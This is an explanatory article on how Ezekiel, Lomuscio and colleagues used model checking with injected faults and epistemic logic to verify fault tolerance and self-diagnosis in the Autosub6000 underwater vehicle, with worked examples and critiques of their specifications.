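# Verifying fault tolerance and self-diagnosis in the Autosub6000 underwater vehicle

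## The vehicle, the danger of faults at sea, and how a program can check a machine's knowledge

Autosub6000 is an autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV), a robot submarine that carries its own power and follows its mission with no cable, no pilot and often no contact with its ship. Engineers at the National Oceanography Centre in Southampton designed and built it to survey the deep ocean floor. In *Verifying fault tolerance and self-diagnosability of an autonomous underwater vehicle* (2011), Ezekiel, Lomuscio and colleagues turned an engineering model of the vehicle into a form that a program could search exhaustively. They added faults to the model and checked whether the modelled vehicle would still respond correctly, and whether its subsystems would "know", in a precise mathematical sense, that something had gone wrong.

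The five authors came from three institutions. Jonathan Ezekiel and Alessio Lomuscio, computer scientists at Imperial College London, contributed the checking methods. Levente Molnar and Sandor Veres worked on engineering at the University of Southampton. Miles Pebody of the National Oceanography Centre knew the vehicle well, having co-written a 1998 description of the control network that the Autosubs use. Veres led the project behind the study. In *All systems go*, a report in The Engineer early in the project, he said that such vehicles are one-offs with no history of quality control, and that the people who deploy them make mistakes because they do not always know how the vehicle works. The magazine called the project European-funded, and the authors acknowledge partial support from Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council.

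### The vehicle and its predecessors

Autosub6000 is 5.5 m long and can dive to 6,000 m. McPhail (2008), in *Autosub6000*, put its "ultimate" range at up to 1,000 km, but with the 5 batteries then fitted, out of a possible 12, it could run for 36 hours and cover 230 km. Ezekiel and colleagues give a range of 1,000 km and an endurance of 8.6 days. These figures imply a speed of about 1.35 m a second, close to the slowest at which McPhail's team had tested the vehicle, so they are best read as upper limits. The depth rating is better supported, because according to *Autosub6000 dives to depth of 3.5 miles* (2009), the vehicle worked below 5,600 m in the Atlantic during trials that autumn.

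Ezekiel and colleagues also mistakenly credit Autosub6000 with 24 hours under Arctic sea ice and a 30 km run beneath an Antarctic ice shelf, citing McPhail for both. McPhail attributes both runs to the earlier Autosub Under Ice programme, and Autosub6000 did not enter the sea until September 2007. Autosub2 made the runs, off Greenland in 2004 and in Antarctica in 2005. Autosub3 made the next long journey under ice, covering 510 km beneath the floating end of Pine Island Glacier, as McPhail, Furlong and colleagues (2009) report in *Exploring beneath the PIG Ice Shelf with the Autosub3 AUV*. The error does not affect the 2011 analysis, and the vehicles are closely related. Autosub6000 has almost the same design as Autosub3 apart from the central section, which holds the batteries, and the team had developed its control and collision-avoidance systems for work under ice.

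### When surfacing is no help

A fault at sea is expensive even when the vehicle survives it. Veres gave The Engineer the example of a failure at a depth of 3 km. The vehicle climbs at 2 m a second and an angle of 30 degrees, so it rises one metre each second and takes about 50 minutes to reach the surface. Repairs can then take a day. At the £1,000 an hour that Veres quoted for a scientific mission, that day costs £24,000, and the oil industry can pay £2,500 an hour. The vehicle in his example was worth more than £1 million.

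These sums hold only if the vehicle comes back up, and its designers took steps to make sure it would. For the first deep trials, McPhail's team made Autosub6000 20 kg buoyant so that it would rise even if every system failed. They also fitted two emergency weights, each of which would add 10 kg of lift when dropped. On the first deep dive, the vehicle stopped its descent at 1,000 m and circled, waiting for an acoustic command to continue. If no command had arrived within an hour, it would have dropped its weights and surfaced. The team had tested the acoustic link only in a tank, over no more than 2 m, and this arrangement kept the vehicle safe if the link failed.

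Rising does not always work, even in open water. In one trial, an altimeter fault sent Autosub2 ploughing along the seabed until its nose filled with sediment. According to the National Oceanography Centre's *Muddy Nose*, it was then too heavy to surface, even after dropping its abort weight. Under an ice shelf, a vehicle cannot surface at all. On 16 February 2005, Autosub2 stopped beneath the Fimbul ice shelf in Antarctica, one mission after its successful run there. Griffiths and Trembanis (2007), in *Eliciting expert judgement for the probability of AUV loss*, place it some 15 km from the open sea, under 250 m of ice. The team located it by its beacon but could not reach it.

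The board of inquiry could not examine the vehicle, so it estimated how likely each possible failure was. It judged an abort command and a loss of power equally likely (Strutt, 2006, *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen*). Under ice, both have much the same result, because a buoyant vehicle rises and lodges against the ice above it. An abort that would have saved Autosub2 in open water may therefore have trapped it. The board judged that the failure most probably originated in manufacture and assembly (52%), followed by maintenance (25%) and design error (14%). It also considered the lack of any formal procedure for assessing reliability or technical risk a major management weakness.

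Model checking examines a design, but it is relevant to more than design faults, which the board's figures suggest are one of the smaller sources of trouble. Even when a fault starts in the workshop, as with a bad connector, control logic that somebody designed determines whether the vehicle carries on, turns back or aborts.

Griffiths and Trembanis illustrate how much the right response to a fault depends on the vehicle's surroundings. Their worked example is a real software bug that left an earlier Autosub circling endlessly at its working depth, seven hours into a mission in 1999. One expert put the chance that such a bug would cause the loss of the vehicle at 0.001 in open water, 0.1 under sea ice and 0.7 under an ice shelf. These figures are one person's judgements, given to show how to fill in a questionnaire, but nobody would dispute that the risk rises in that order.

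### Searching every possible behaviour

Engineers usually look for bad responses by testing the vehicle or simulating it. Each test or simulation follows one sequence of events, such as an obstacle appearing and then the battery running low. If the vehicle responds badly only when the battery runs low during a retreat from an obstacle, someone has to think of trying that combination. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of components. Ten components with four states each have 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, joint states, without counting the different orders in which events can occur.

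In model checking, an engineer writes a finite-state model M of the system and a specification φ, a formula stating a property the system should have. A program then determines whether M satisfies φ (written `M ⊨ φ`) across every behaviour the model allows. If the property fails, the program can usually produce a counterexample, a sequence of steps that leads to the failure. If the property holds, the result is a proof, which no number of successful tests can provide. The proof is about the model, so it applies to the vehicle only as far as the model is accurate.

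Ezekiel and colleagues used a model called an interpreted system, which suits a machine made of several parts that act on their own and exchange messages. Each part is an agent. In the Autosub6000 study, the agents include the surrounding environment, the human operator on the ship, and subsystems such as mission control and the echosounder. Ezekiel and Lomuscio (2010), in *A methodology for automatic diagnosability analysis*, give each agent a finite set of local states and a finite set of actions. A local state is everything the agent registers at an instant. A protocol lists the actions open to the agent in each local state. An evolution function determines the agent's next local state from its current one, the environment's current one and the actions that all the agents take together. A global state combines the local states of all agents at one instant.

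The model also needs a set of starting states and a list of which basic statements, such as "the battery is low", are true in each global state. From the starting states, the program works out the reachable states, which are those that some sequence of permitted actions can produce. These may be a small fraction of all conceivable combinations. For instance, if mission control always ends the mission when the battery runs low, no reachable state will combine a battery that died long ago with a mission still under way.

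### The language of the specifications

The specifications are written in CTLK, a logic that adds operators for knowledge to a standard logic of branching time. Time branches because the model usually allows more than one next step. A run is one complete, endless path through the branches. Besides the ordinary connectives (¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", → for "if … then"), the study uses five operators.

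| Formula | Plain reading |
|---|---|
| `AG φ` | On every run from here, φ holds at every moment. |
| `AF φ` | On every run from here, φ holds sooner or later, with no limit on how long that takes. |
| `E(φ U ψ)` | On at least one run from here, ψ comes true at some moment, and φ holds at every moment before it. |
| `K_i φ` | Agent i knows φ. |
| `E_Γ φ` | Every agent in the group Γ knows φ. |

The letter E has two meanings. It means "there exists a run" in front of a bracket with U inside, and "everybody knows" when a group is attached. The operators can be nested. For example, `AG(low → AF ending)` means that on every run, whenever the battery is low, the mission eventually enters its ending phase.

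By definition, an agent knows φ in a global state if φ is true in every reachable state where that agent's local state is the same. This depends on how much the agent's local state reveals about the rest of the system, and doesn't require belief or reasoning, so the definition applies to a battery monitor as well as to a person.

A toy model with three reachable states shows how it works. Mission control has one signal for stopping, whatever the reason.

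| State | Battery | Path ahead | Power monitor registers | Mission control registers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | good | clear | voltage normal | carry on |
| B | low | clear | voltage low | end the mission |
| C | good | blocked | voltage normal | end the mission |

Suppose the system is in state B, where the battery is low and the path is clear. Mission control (M) registers "end the mission" in both B and C, so it knows only what is true in both states. `K_M low` is false because the battery is good in C, and `K_M blocked` is false because the path is clear in B. But "the battery is low or the path is blocked" holds in both states, so `K_M(low ∨ blocked)` is true. Mission control knows that one of the two problems is present but cannot tell which. The power monitor registers "voltage low" only in B, so in B it knows that the battery is low, and hence that `low ∨ blocked` is true. Both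 members of the group therefore know `low ∨ blocked` in B. In C, the power monitor does not know it, because it registers the same thing as in A, where nothing is wrong.

Knowledge in this sense is never mistaken, because the actual state is always among the states compared. It also depends on what else could have happened. If the model gains a fault that can stop the power monitor's message from arriving, a fourth state D becomes reachable, in which the battery is low but mission control still registers "carry on". Mission control previously knew in state A that the battery was good, but now it does not, because it cannot distinguish A from D. Adding a possible fault to a model can therefore remove knowledge even on runs where the fault never occurs.

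### Three properties of a system with faults

A language that expresses both time and knowledge lets us write three engineering notions as formulas that a program can check. Let f stand for "the fault has occurred" and p for a property the vehicle must have.

Fault tolerance means that the vehicle keeps the required property p despite the fault f. In outline this is `AG(f → p)`, meaning that on every run, p holds whenever the fault has occurred. Recoverability is weaker, since the vehicle may lose the property for a time as long as it regains it, roughly `AG(f → AF p)`. Diagnosability means that the fault can be detected from what is observable. For an agent i, this is in outline `AG(f → AF K_i f)`, meaning that once the fault has occurred, the agent eventually knows it. The first two properties need only the operators for time, but diagnosability is hard to express without the knowledge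 operator K, which is the main reason for using CTLK instead of a simpler logic.

In the three-state model, mission control can diagnose "low battery or blocked path" but cannot diagnose either problem on its own. Whether that is enough depends on what it has to do next. Ezekiel and Lomuscio give an example from computer networks. Knowing that one of several temporary faults has occurred may be enough to resend a lost message, but rerouting traffic around a broken workstation may require knowing exactly which fault occurred. If low power and a blocked path both require ending the mission, the less specific diagnosis is enough.

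### What was new in 2011

Most of the necessary methods already existed. Ezekiel and Lomuscio (2009), in *Combining fault injection and model checking to verify fault tolerance*, had shown how to add faults to a model of interacting agents and check the result, but the method's trials had been on network protocols. Other researchers had model-checked an underwater vehicle in 2006 without considering fault tolerance, recovery or diagnosis, and an avionics tool handled injected faults but not diagnosability. Southampton's process for turning an engineering model into a verified design had been applied only to illustrative examples. Pebody was also involved in a separate effort to build an automated diagnosis system for the same vehicle, described in *Formal Methods for Automated Diagnosis of Autosub 6000* (Ernits, Dearden and Pebody).

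The paper describes methods for verifying systems of agents as still "largely untested in any reasonably large and realistic scenario". Autosub6000 offered such a scenario because it was a working vehicle whose subsystems each controlled a part of it and had not necessarily been designed to work together.

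## From an engineering model to a model with faults in it

Ezekiel and colleagues applied the Southampton process, called the integrity and fault assessment system (IFAS), to Autosub6000. In IFAS, an engineer builds a model of the vehicle, converts it into a finite one, writes the requirements as formulas, runs a model checker on them, and uses any counterexamples to correct the model. Ezekiel and colleagues kept this order and added fault injection at the requirements stage so that the formulas could refer to faults.

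### Building and translating the model

The team first studied the existing design in detail and consulted its engineers. They then modelled the vehicle in Simulink and Stateflow, which engineers already use widely. Simulink represents continuous dynamics, such as the change in depth during a dive, and Stateflow represents control logic as charts of states and transitions. The finished file was 15,000 lines long and took up 450 KB.

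The team first checked the model through extensive simulation. A compiler then translated the Stateflow charts into ISPL, the input language of MCMAS, Imperial's model checker for systems of agents. Molnar and Veres (2009) had introduced this automatic translation in *Verification of autonomous underwater vehicles using formal logic*. It saves the engineers from translating the model again by hand after every correction. An ISPL program lists each agent's variables, actions, protocol and evolution rules, so it corresponds directly to an interpreted system.

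### What happens to depth and voltage

MCMAS needs a finite model, but depth and battery voltage vary continuously. Molnar and Veres, in *Hybrid Automata Dicretising Agents for Formal Modelling of Robots*, start from hybrid automata. A hybrid automaton has a finite set of modes, a finite set of real-valued variables, and transitions between the modes. Labels on the transitions let several automata change mode together. For each mode, the definition specifies how the variables can change over time and which values they may take. It also includes a set of initial states. A state is a pair (l, v), where l is the current mode and v gives the values of all the variables.

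In a simplified dive with invented numbers, depth increases by 1 m a second in the mode "diving" and decreases at the same rate in "climbing". The mission has a depth limit of 5,000 m, and an abort beyond that limit switches the vehicle from diving to climbing. Each state is a pair of mode and depth, so there are infinitely many states. To discretise the model, an engineer replaces the depth with the predicate "the vehicle is deeper than 5,000 m", which is either true or false. The model then has four states, because the predicate can be true or false in each of the two modes.

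| Discrete state | Possible next states |
|---|---|
| diving, within the limit | the same, or diving and too deep |
| diving, too deep | the same, or climbing and too deep |
| climbing, too deep | the same, or climbing and within the limit |
| climbing, within the limit | the same |

A vehicle diving at 1,000 m is more than an hour from the limit, and one at 4,990 m is ten seconds from it, but both are in the first state. The discrete model records that the vehicle can cross the limit, but not how long it takes. It also allows a run that stays in the first state forever, which is impossible for a vehicle sinking at a steady rate. Unless the engineer rules out such runs, a formula requiring something to happen "sooner or later" may fail because of behaviour that could not occur at sea.

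Voltage works the same way. The vehicle's power node notifies mission control when the voltage falls below a preset level, so this part of the logic needs only two values, "normal" and "low". Good predicates divide values at the thresholds where the vehicle's behaviour changes.

Molnar and Veres write their predicates as sentences in a restricted form of English. Each sentence compiles into a routine that returns true or false, so engineers can both read and run the abstraction. They also state a theorem that there is always a discrete system that "bisimulates" the original, meaning that each can match the other's steps, but they omit the proof for lack of space. For Autosub6000, they discretised the subsystems separately and combined the results.

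### The 27 agents

The translation produced 27 agents. One of them, MScriptEx, represents mission control, which sends instructions to the control, actuator and sensor systems. On the real vehicle, mission control works through a script that the operators write for each mission. According to Ernits and colleagues, each element of the script waits for any one of up to three events and then issues commands. In one of their examples, mission control sets the motor to 320 W and the depth to 2,000 m when the vehicle reaches a position or a timer runs out. Operators can add up to two alternative endings and choose the events that trigger them. The model marks these endings with states called mission termination exceptions.

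Obstacle avoidance operates below the level of the script. The Echosounder agent detects objects in the vehicle's path. The horizontal avoidance agent, HorizAvoidStrat, then turns the vehicle through 180 degrees, takes it back along its path to a safe distance, and tries a new track parallel to the original. Three other agents help navigate the retreat. An avoidance timer measures how long the process has lasted, and a retreat counter records how many times the vehicle has turned back. Both have limits, so the vehicle cannot keep retrying until its battery runs out.

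An earlier vehicle, Autosub2, had needed this sort of persistence on 22 August 2004, when it was returning from a 144 km mission under Arctic ice and met a deep ridge of ice that had drifted across its route. *Autonomous underwater vehicle collision avoidance for under-ice exploration* (Pebody, 2008) reports that it found a way round after three attempts. Autosub6000 normally flies over obstacles and turns back to retry only if it cannot, according to McPhail, Furlong and Pebody (2010) in *Low-altitude terrain following and collision avoidance*. *A New Collision Avoidance System for the Autosub6000 Autonomous Underwater Vehicle* (Furlong, McPhail and Pebody, 2009) described the design of its avoidance system in August 2009, when the system was still under development.

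The remaining main agents deal with power, emergencies and recovery:

- PowerNode represents the battery and notifies mission control when the voltage is too low.
- EmergencyAbort represents the emergency abort system, which receives a notification if the mission has lasted too long or the vehicle is too deep.
- HomingSystem steers the vehicle towards the ship when it receives a homing signal.
- Human represents the operator, who watches from the ship and can have an acoustic beacon lowered to trigger the homing system.
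- Environment represents the hazardous surroundings. Designers rarely know exactly where a robot will operate, so Molnar and Veres recommend modelling the general characteristics of an environment instead of one fixed place.

### How the compiler injects a fault

So far, the model describes only how the vehicle should work. To add a fault, the engineer specifies the affected agent and variable, the kind of fault and its timing. A second compiler, developed at Imperial, produces a mutated model containing both correct and faulty behaviour.

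It first adds a fault injection agent, which controls when the fault occurs. In the 2009 version by Ezekiel and Lomuscio, this agent has two actions, `inject` and `dont_inject`. The agent starts each run as either "not faulty" or "faulty" and stays that way throughout the run. If it is "not faulty", only `dont_inject` is available. If it is "faulty", both actions are available at every tick of the model's clock. MCMAS explores both choices at each tick, so it covers every pattern of an intermittent fault.

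Next, the compiler changes the transitions of the affected agent. The original transitions now apply only when the injector performs `dont_inject`, and new ones apply when it performs `inject`. The new transitions depend on the type of fault:

- **Invert** switches a two-valued variable to its other value.
- **Stuck at** keeps the variable at its current value.
- **Random** allows the variable to take either value.
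- **Value replace** substitutes one value for another whenever the agent would have set the first. A power monitor might register "low" each time it should register "normal".
- **Stuck at select** freezes the variable only if it has a particular value, like a valve that jams only when closed.

By 2010, Ezekiel and Lomuscio had added more timing options. A fault could occur constantly or at random, begin or stop at a random moment, or depend on an earlier action. Engineers could combine these options.

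Finally, the compiler adds propositions that let formulas refer to the fault. `faulty` means the fault can occur at some point in this run. `injecting` means it can occur at the current tick, and `injected` means it does occur then. `stopped` means it has occurred and can no longer occur. For example, if a fault can occur at random from tick 3 to tick 5, and does occur at ticks 3 and 5, then `faulty` holds throughout the run, `injecting` holds at ticks 3, 4 and 5, `injected` holds at ticks 3 and 5, and `stopped` holds from tick 6 onwards.

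| Tick | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `faulty` | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| `injecting` | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| `injected` | no | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| `stopped` | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

At tick 4, `injecting` is true although nothing goes wrong. On a run that starts as "not faulty", all four propositions remain false.

### A receiver that acknowledges a bit it never got

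Ezekiel and Lomuscio first demonstrated the method on the bit-transmission problem. A sender S has to transmit one bit to a receiver R over a channel that can lose messages in either direction. S keeps sending the bit until it receives an acknowledgement. R stays silent until the bit arrives and then keeps sending acknowledgements.

The protocol should guarantee that once S has an acknowledgement, S knows that R knows the bit. If `recack` means that S has received an acknowledgement, the property p is

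`recack → K_S(K_R(bit=0) ∨ K_R(bit=1))`

In the original model, p always holds. R sends an acknowledgement only after the bit has arrived, so in every reachable state where S has an acknowledgement, R has the correct bit.

The fault inverts `rec`, the variable that records whether R has received the bit.

| Change in `rec` | Original condition | Condition in the mutated model |
|---|---|---|
| false to true | the bit arrives | the bit arrives and the injector performs `dont_inject` |
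| false to true | none | the injector performs `inject` |
| true to false | none | the injector performs `inject` |

Suppose the bit is 1 and the channel loses the first message. At the same tick, the fault changes `rec` from false to true, so R sends an acknowledgement. If the acknowledgement gets through, S stops transmitting and the bit never arrives. R's variable for the bit's value could have started at 0 or 1, so R may be left with the wrong value.

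Ezekiel and Lomuscio checked several versions of p on the mutated model. One version uses the operator EF, which means "eventually, on at least one run from the current state".

| Formula | Plain reading | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| `AG p` | p always holds, whatever happens. | false |
| `AG(¬faulty → p)` | p holds on runs where the fault cannot occur. | true |
| `AG(¬injected → p)` | p holds at every tick when the fault is not occurring. | false |
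| `AG(injected → EF p)` | After the fault occurs, p can still hold at some point. | false |

The first formula fails because of runs like the one above. The third fails because a fault at an earlier tick may have caused the acknowledgement. The fourth fails because S has stopped sending by then, so the mistake can't be repaired.

The second result conflicts with the definition of knowledge in the same paper. S's local state contains only the bit and whether an acknowledgement has arrived. On a run where the fault cannot occur, if the bit is 1 and S has received a genuine acknowledgement, S is in the same local state as on some faulty run where R never received the bit. S therefore does not know that R has the bit, so the formula should be false under that definition.

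Restricting a formula to fault-free runs works if the formula is only about what happens. On those runs, R holds the correct bit whenever S has an acknowledgement. To find out what the agents know when faults are impossible, it is safer to check p on the original model, where Ezekiel and Lomuscio also found it true.

### Thirteen faults for Autosub6000

Ezekiel and colleagues worked with Autosub6000's engineers to choose thirteen faults that the vehicle might encounter on a real mission. They wanted to test mission control, the homing system, the emergency abort system and obstacle avoidance. The paper describes nine of the faults.

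| Name | What happens |
|---|---|
| VehicleAppearsFaulty (VAF) | The human operator sees that the vehicle appears faulty. |
| PowerLow (PL) | Battery power is low. |
| AvoidTimerFail (ATF) | Obstacle avoidance has gone on too long. |
| RetryTrackAvoidanceFail (RTA) | The vehicle has tried to retreat too many times. |
| RPAAvoidanceFail (RPAAF) | During avoidance, there are no demands to send to position control. |
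| Horiz.Avoid.Fail (HAF) | Horizontal avoidance fails to avoid an obstacle. |
| EchosounderDetects (ED) | The echosounder has detected an object ahead. |
| MinIceRange (MIR) | The vehicle has reached its minimum clearance from the ice. |
| MinAltRange (MAR) | The vehicle has reached its minimum altitude. |

Several of these are adverse events rather than breakdowns. An echosounder that detects an object ahead is working properly. Reaching the minimum ice clearance or altitude is a situation the vehicle has to handle, and a battery can run low simply because the mission has been long. Even avoidance can fail without a broken part, since an obstacle may be too wide to get round. RPAAF, in which position control has no demands to follow, comes closest to an internal malfunction.

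The technique works equally well for both kinds of problem, because an injector can trigger any event whose timing the designers do not control. For ED, however, "fault tolerance" means responding correctly to an obstacle rather than coping with a broken echosounder. None of the nine faults is an echosounder that misses an object or a power monitor that reports the wrong voltage, although the compiler's rules could express both.

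Each fault has its own injection agent, so the thirteen faults bring the total from 27 agents to 40. Each injection agent can start as "faulty" or "not faulty", which gives 2¹³, or 8,192, combinations of faults that may occur on a run. The model checker can therefore examine a battery running low during a retreat from an obstacle without anyone writing that scenario.

### Inspecting the faults and correcting the model

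A mutated ISPL program is hard to check by eye, especially for an engineer who does not use the language. The team therefore translated the mutated program back into Stateflow charts. *System verification of autonomous underwater vehicles by model checking* (Molnar and Veres, 2009) had already described a route from ISPL to Stateflow. The charts let the team see what each fault did and check that they had defined it as intended.

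When a specification failed, MCMAS produced a counterexample, and the team followed its steps through the same charts to find the cause. After they corrected the model, the compiler injected the saved faults again and the team rechecked the same specifications. They did not have to redefine the faults or rewrite the formulas each time.

This process exposed bugs that simulation had missed. Ezekiel and colleagues attribute them to minor oversights in their own analysis of the design, so the errors were in the model, not in Autosub6000. They argue that correcting these errors increased confidence in the model. That is reasonable for errors that make a specification fail, since the failure produces a counterexample to investigate. An error that makes a specification pass when it should fail produces no counterexample, and is likely to be found only by comparing the model with the vehicle or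 its design.

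## What was checked and what the answers mean

Ezekiel and colleagues wrote 85 specifications with the vehicle's engineers and used MCMAS to check them on the mutated model. The check took just under two hours on a 3.2 GHz processor and used about 203 MB of memory. Of 6.2 × 10²⁷ possible states, about 4.7 × 10¹⁰ were reachable.

MCMAS stores sets of states as ordered binary decision diagrams instead of listing each state. A list of all 47 billion states could not have fit in 203 MB, which provides only one bit for every 29 of them. A diagram is a branching chart of yes-or-no tests on the model's variables, with identical branches merged. A set like "every state in which the battery is low" may need only one test, however many states it contains.

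The team published five of the 85 specifications, and MCMAS evaluated all five as true. The results for the other 80 are unknown. The team writes that MCMAS "verified all of the specifications", but this may mean only that it finished checking them. In their 2009 paper, Ezekiel and Lomuscio use the same verb for a false result, writing that "MCMAS verifies the specification as false".

### Low power ends the mission

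Each fault name in the formulas has a suffix that shows which of the compiler's propositions it refers to. `VAF_f` means the vehicle can appear faulty to the operator at some point in this run (`faulty`). `PL_s` means the low-power event has occurred and can no longer occur (`stopped`). `PL_is` means the event can occur now, or has occurred and can no longer occur (`injecting` or `stopped`).

The first specification concerns low power:

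`AG((¬VAF_f ∧ PL_s) → AF mte1)`

On every run where the vehicle cannot appear faulty to the operator, once the low-power event ends, mission control eventually enters `mte1`, the first mission termination exception.

This resembles a general pattern for fault tolerance, `AG((¬faulty_j ∧ faulty_k) → φ)`, which tests whether φ holds when fault k can occur and fault j cannot. The team excluded VAF, presumably because an operator who sees trouble can use the acoustic beacon to call the vehicle home, which ends the mission another way. The other eleven faults can still occur, so the result covers low power alongside all 2,048 (2¹¹) combinations of them.

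The result depends on the timing of the fault. If the injector could trigger low power at any tick until the end of the run, `PL_s` would never become true, and the formula would hold without testing anything. Ezekiel and colleagues do not give the timing they chose. Checking `EF(¬VAF_f ∧ PL_s)` would show whether the triggering condition can arise on at least one run.

### What mission control knows when it ends the mission

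The second specification describes what mission control (M) knows in `mte1`:

`AG(mte1 → (K_M(ATF_is ∨ PL_is ∨ RPAAF_is ∨ RTA_is ∨ HAF_is) ∧ ¬K_M ATF_is ∧ ¬K_M PL_is ∧ ¬K_M RPAAF_is ∧ ¬K_M RTA_is ∧ ¬K_M HAF_is))`

Whenever mission control is in `mte1`, it knows that the battery is low or that obstacle avoidance has failed in one of four ways, but it does not know which of these five faults has occurred.

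`PL_is` can be true before the battery runs low, because `injecting` means only that the event can occur. But if mission control knows that at least one of the five faults can occur or has occurred, then at least one must have occurred. Suppose none has occurred so far on some run. The model also allows a run with exactly the same events in which all five injectors started as "not faulty", so none of the faults can ever occur. Mission control has the same local state on both runs, so it cannot know on the first run that one of the faults can occur or has occurred.

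Ezekiel and colleagues take the result as evidence that mission control can diagnose low power or an avoidance failure. That is partly right. `mte1` is a state of mission control itself, so any global state that mission control cannot distinguish from an `mte1` state is also an `mte1` state. The positive half of the formula is therefore equivalent to a statement without knowledge, namely that mission control never enters `mte1` unless one of the five faults has occurred. This rules out false alarms but not missed faults, since an avoidance failure that never led to `mte1` would not violate the formula.

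The general pattern for diagnosability does cover missed alarms:

`¬E(¬injected_j U (injected_j ∧ ¬AF K_i(injecting_j ∨ stopped_j)))`

It rules out any run on which fault j occurs for the first time and agent i may then never find out about it. For low power, the first specification fills the gap if its triggering condition can arise, because it guarantees that mission control reaches `mte1`. No published specification does this for the avoidance failures.

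The negative half shows that mission control never knows that the battery is low. Whenever the battery is low in `mte1`, another reachable state looks the same to mission control, but in that state the battery is fine and avoidance has failed. This is a limitation, and it would be odd to require it. If the engineers added a variable recording which message ended the mission, mission control would probably know the cause, and the specification would then fail even though the vehicle had improved.

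This coarse diagnosis may be enough in open water, where surfacing and waiting for the ship may suit both a low battery and a blocked path. Under ice, the best responses can differ, because a vehicle with plenty of power can take a long detour around an obstacle, but one with a low battery needs the shortest way out. If `mte1` starts the same ending in both cases, the operators have to write an ending that works both with little power and with the path ahead blocked.

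The specification also does not establish whether mission control can sometimes narrow down the cause. It tests the full group of five faults and each fault alone, but not the 25 groups of two, three or four faults. On some runs, mission control might know that avoidance has failed without knowing how.

### Finding the most specific diagnosis

In 2010, Ezekiel and Lomuscio published an algorithm that searches for such intermediate diagnoses. The fault injection compiler included it, but the team had not yet tried it on Autosub6000.

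For a given agent and fault j, the algorithm goes through the groups of faults that contain j, from smallest to largest. It uses the diagnosability pattern to test whether, after j first occurs, the agent eventually knows that some fault in the group has occurred. When a group passes, the algorithm records it and skips all larger groups that contain it, because an agent that knows "j or k" also knows "j or k or l".

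Ezekiel and Lomuscio give an example with four faults, j, k, l and m:

| Group size | Groups tested | Groups that pass | Groups skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {j} | none | none |
| 2 | {j, k}, {j, l}, {j, m} | {j, k} | none |
| 3 | {j, l, m} | {j, l, m} | {j, k, l}, {j, k, m} |
| 4 | none | none | {j, k, l, m} |

The algorithm needs five tests instead of eight and returns two diagnoses, "j or k" and "j or l or m".

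They tried it on a token ring, a computer network in which nodes pass a token around a circle. The model had six nodes, four faults and about 230,000 reachable states, and the analysis took 22 minutes. One node, the active monitor, has to handle temporary faults. When one occurred, the monitor could detect that there was a fault, but not whether it was temporary or serious. Like mission control on Autosub6000, it had a coarse diagnosis, and it used the same mechanism for every fault.

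Autosub6000 would be a much larger job. With thirteen faults, each fault belongs to 2¹², or 4,096, groups, and the algorithm tests all of them if an agent cannot diagnose the fault at all. Across 27 agents and thirteen faults, that could mean 1,437,696 tests. The 85 specifications averaged about 85 seconds each, and at that rate the tests would take nearly four years. This estimate is probably too high, because the average includes finding the reachable states, which MCMAS need not repeat for every formula. Testing the full group of thirteen first would also help, because if an agent cannot tell that one of the thirteen faults has occurred, no smaller group can pass and the other 4,095 tests are unnecessary.

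### How news of an obstacle spreads

The other three specifications concern how knowledge of an obstacle passes from one agent to another. Here, `obstacle` stands for `ED_is ∨ (MIR_is ∧ MAR_is)`. It is true when the echosounder has detected an object ahead, or when the vehicle has reached both its minimum ice clearance and its minimum altitude, so it has no room to pass above or below.

| Knowledge passes | Formula |
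|---|---|
| from the echosounder to the avoidance strategy | `¬E(¬K_Echo ED_is U (K_Echo ED_is ∧ ¬AF K_Avoid obstacle))` |
| from the avoidance strategy to the timer | `¬E(¬K_Avoid obstacle U (K_Avoid obstacle ∧ ¬AF K_Timer obstacle))` |
| from the avoidance strategy to a group | `¬E(¬K_Avoid obstacle U (K_Avoid obstacle ∧ ¬AF E_G obstacle))` |

The group G consists of the avoidance timer, the retreat counter, and two agents that help navigate the retreat, SPMeter and RTLength. Each formula requires that whenever the sender learns of the obstacle, the receiver eventually learns of it too. For the group, all four members must know at the same moment.

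The group result implies the timer result. The timer belongs to G, so on any run where everyone in G eventually knows `obstacle`, the timer eventually knows it too. The converse does not hold, because even if each of the four agents were certain to find out eventually, one might lose the knowledge before another gained it, so all four might never know it at the same time.

Knowledge can become less specific as it passes from the echosounder to the avoidance strategy. The echosounder's knowledge is that an object is ahead, but the avoidance strategy needs only the knowledge that either an object is ahead or there is no room above and below. This is enough if retreating is the right response in both cases.

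These formulas are evaluated from the start of a run, so they cover only the first time the sender comes to know of the obstacle. Ezekiel and Lomuscio note that repeated faults need a different formula. The limitation matters for a vehicle that retreats and tries a parallel track, where it may meet another object. The formula `AG(K_Echo ED_is → AF K_Avoid obstacle)` would also cover later detections.

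### Knowledge without memory

The modeller ascribes knowledge to the agents from outside, and no agent has a variable for what it knows. For example, if the avoidance timer runs only while the vehicle is avoiding an obstacle, then a running timer is said to "know" about the obstacle, although it only counts. The obstacle results show that each agent's local state reliably reflects the presence of an obstacle, but not that the agent uses this information.

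The agents also remember only what their current local state stores. Raimondi, Pecheur and Lomuscio pointed this out in *Applications of model checking for multi-agent systems* (2005), where they compared MCMAS with another way of checking diagnosability. Their example came from Livingstone, a NASA system for diagnosing faults in spacecraft and other machines. Ernits, Dearden and Pebody used Livingstone's successor in their work on Autosub6000. The example was a circuit with a power source, seven circuit breakers and four LEDs. One diagnoser could see the output of the source, and another could see the LEDs. Even by pooling their knowledge, they could not always tell whether a component was faulty, because a breaker that was correctly switched off could look the same as a broken one.

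The other method uses a "twin model", which contains two copies of the system. The model checker forces both copies to produce the same observations and looks for a state in which one copy is faulty and the other is not. If it finds one, no observer can reliably detect the fault. Raimondi and colleagues reached the same negative result this way. The twin check needed 10.47 seconds and 235 Boolean variables in the NuSMV model checker, while MCMAS needed 2.39 seconds and 90 variables. However, a tool could generate the twin model automatically, while the MCMAS model had to be written by hand.

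The two methods also make different assumptions about memory. The twins have to match at every step, so the twin check assumes an observer with a full record of past observations. MCMAS compares only current local states. A fault could pass the twin check but fail in MCMAS if the agent's current local state no longer records the evidence.

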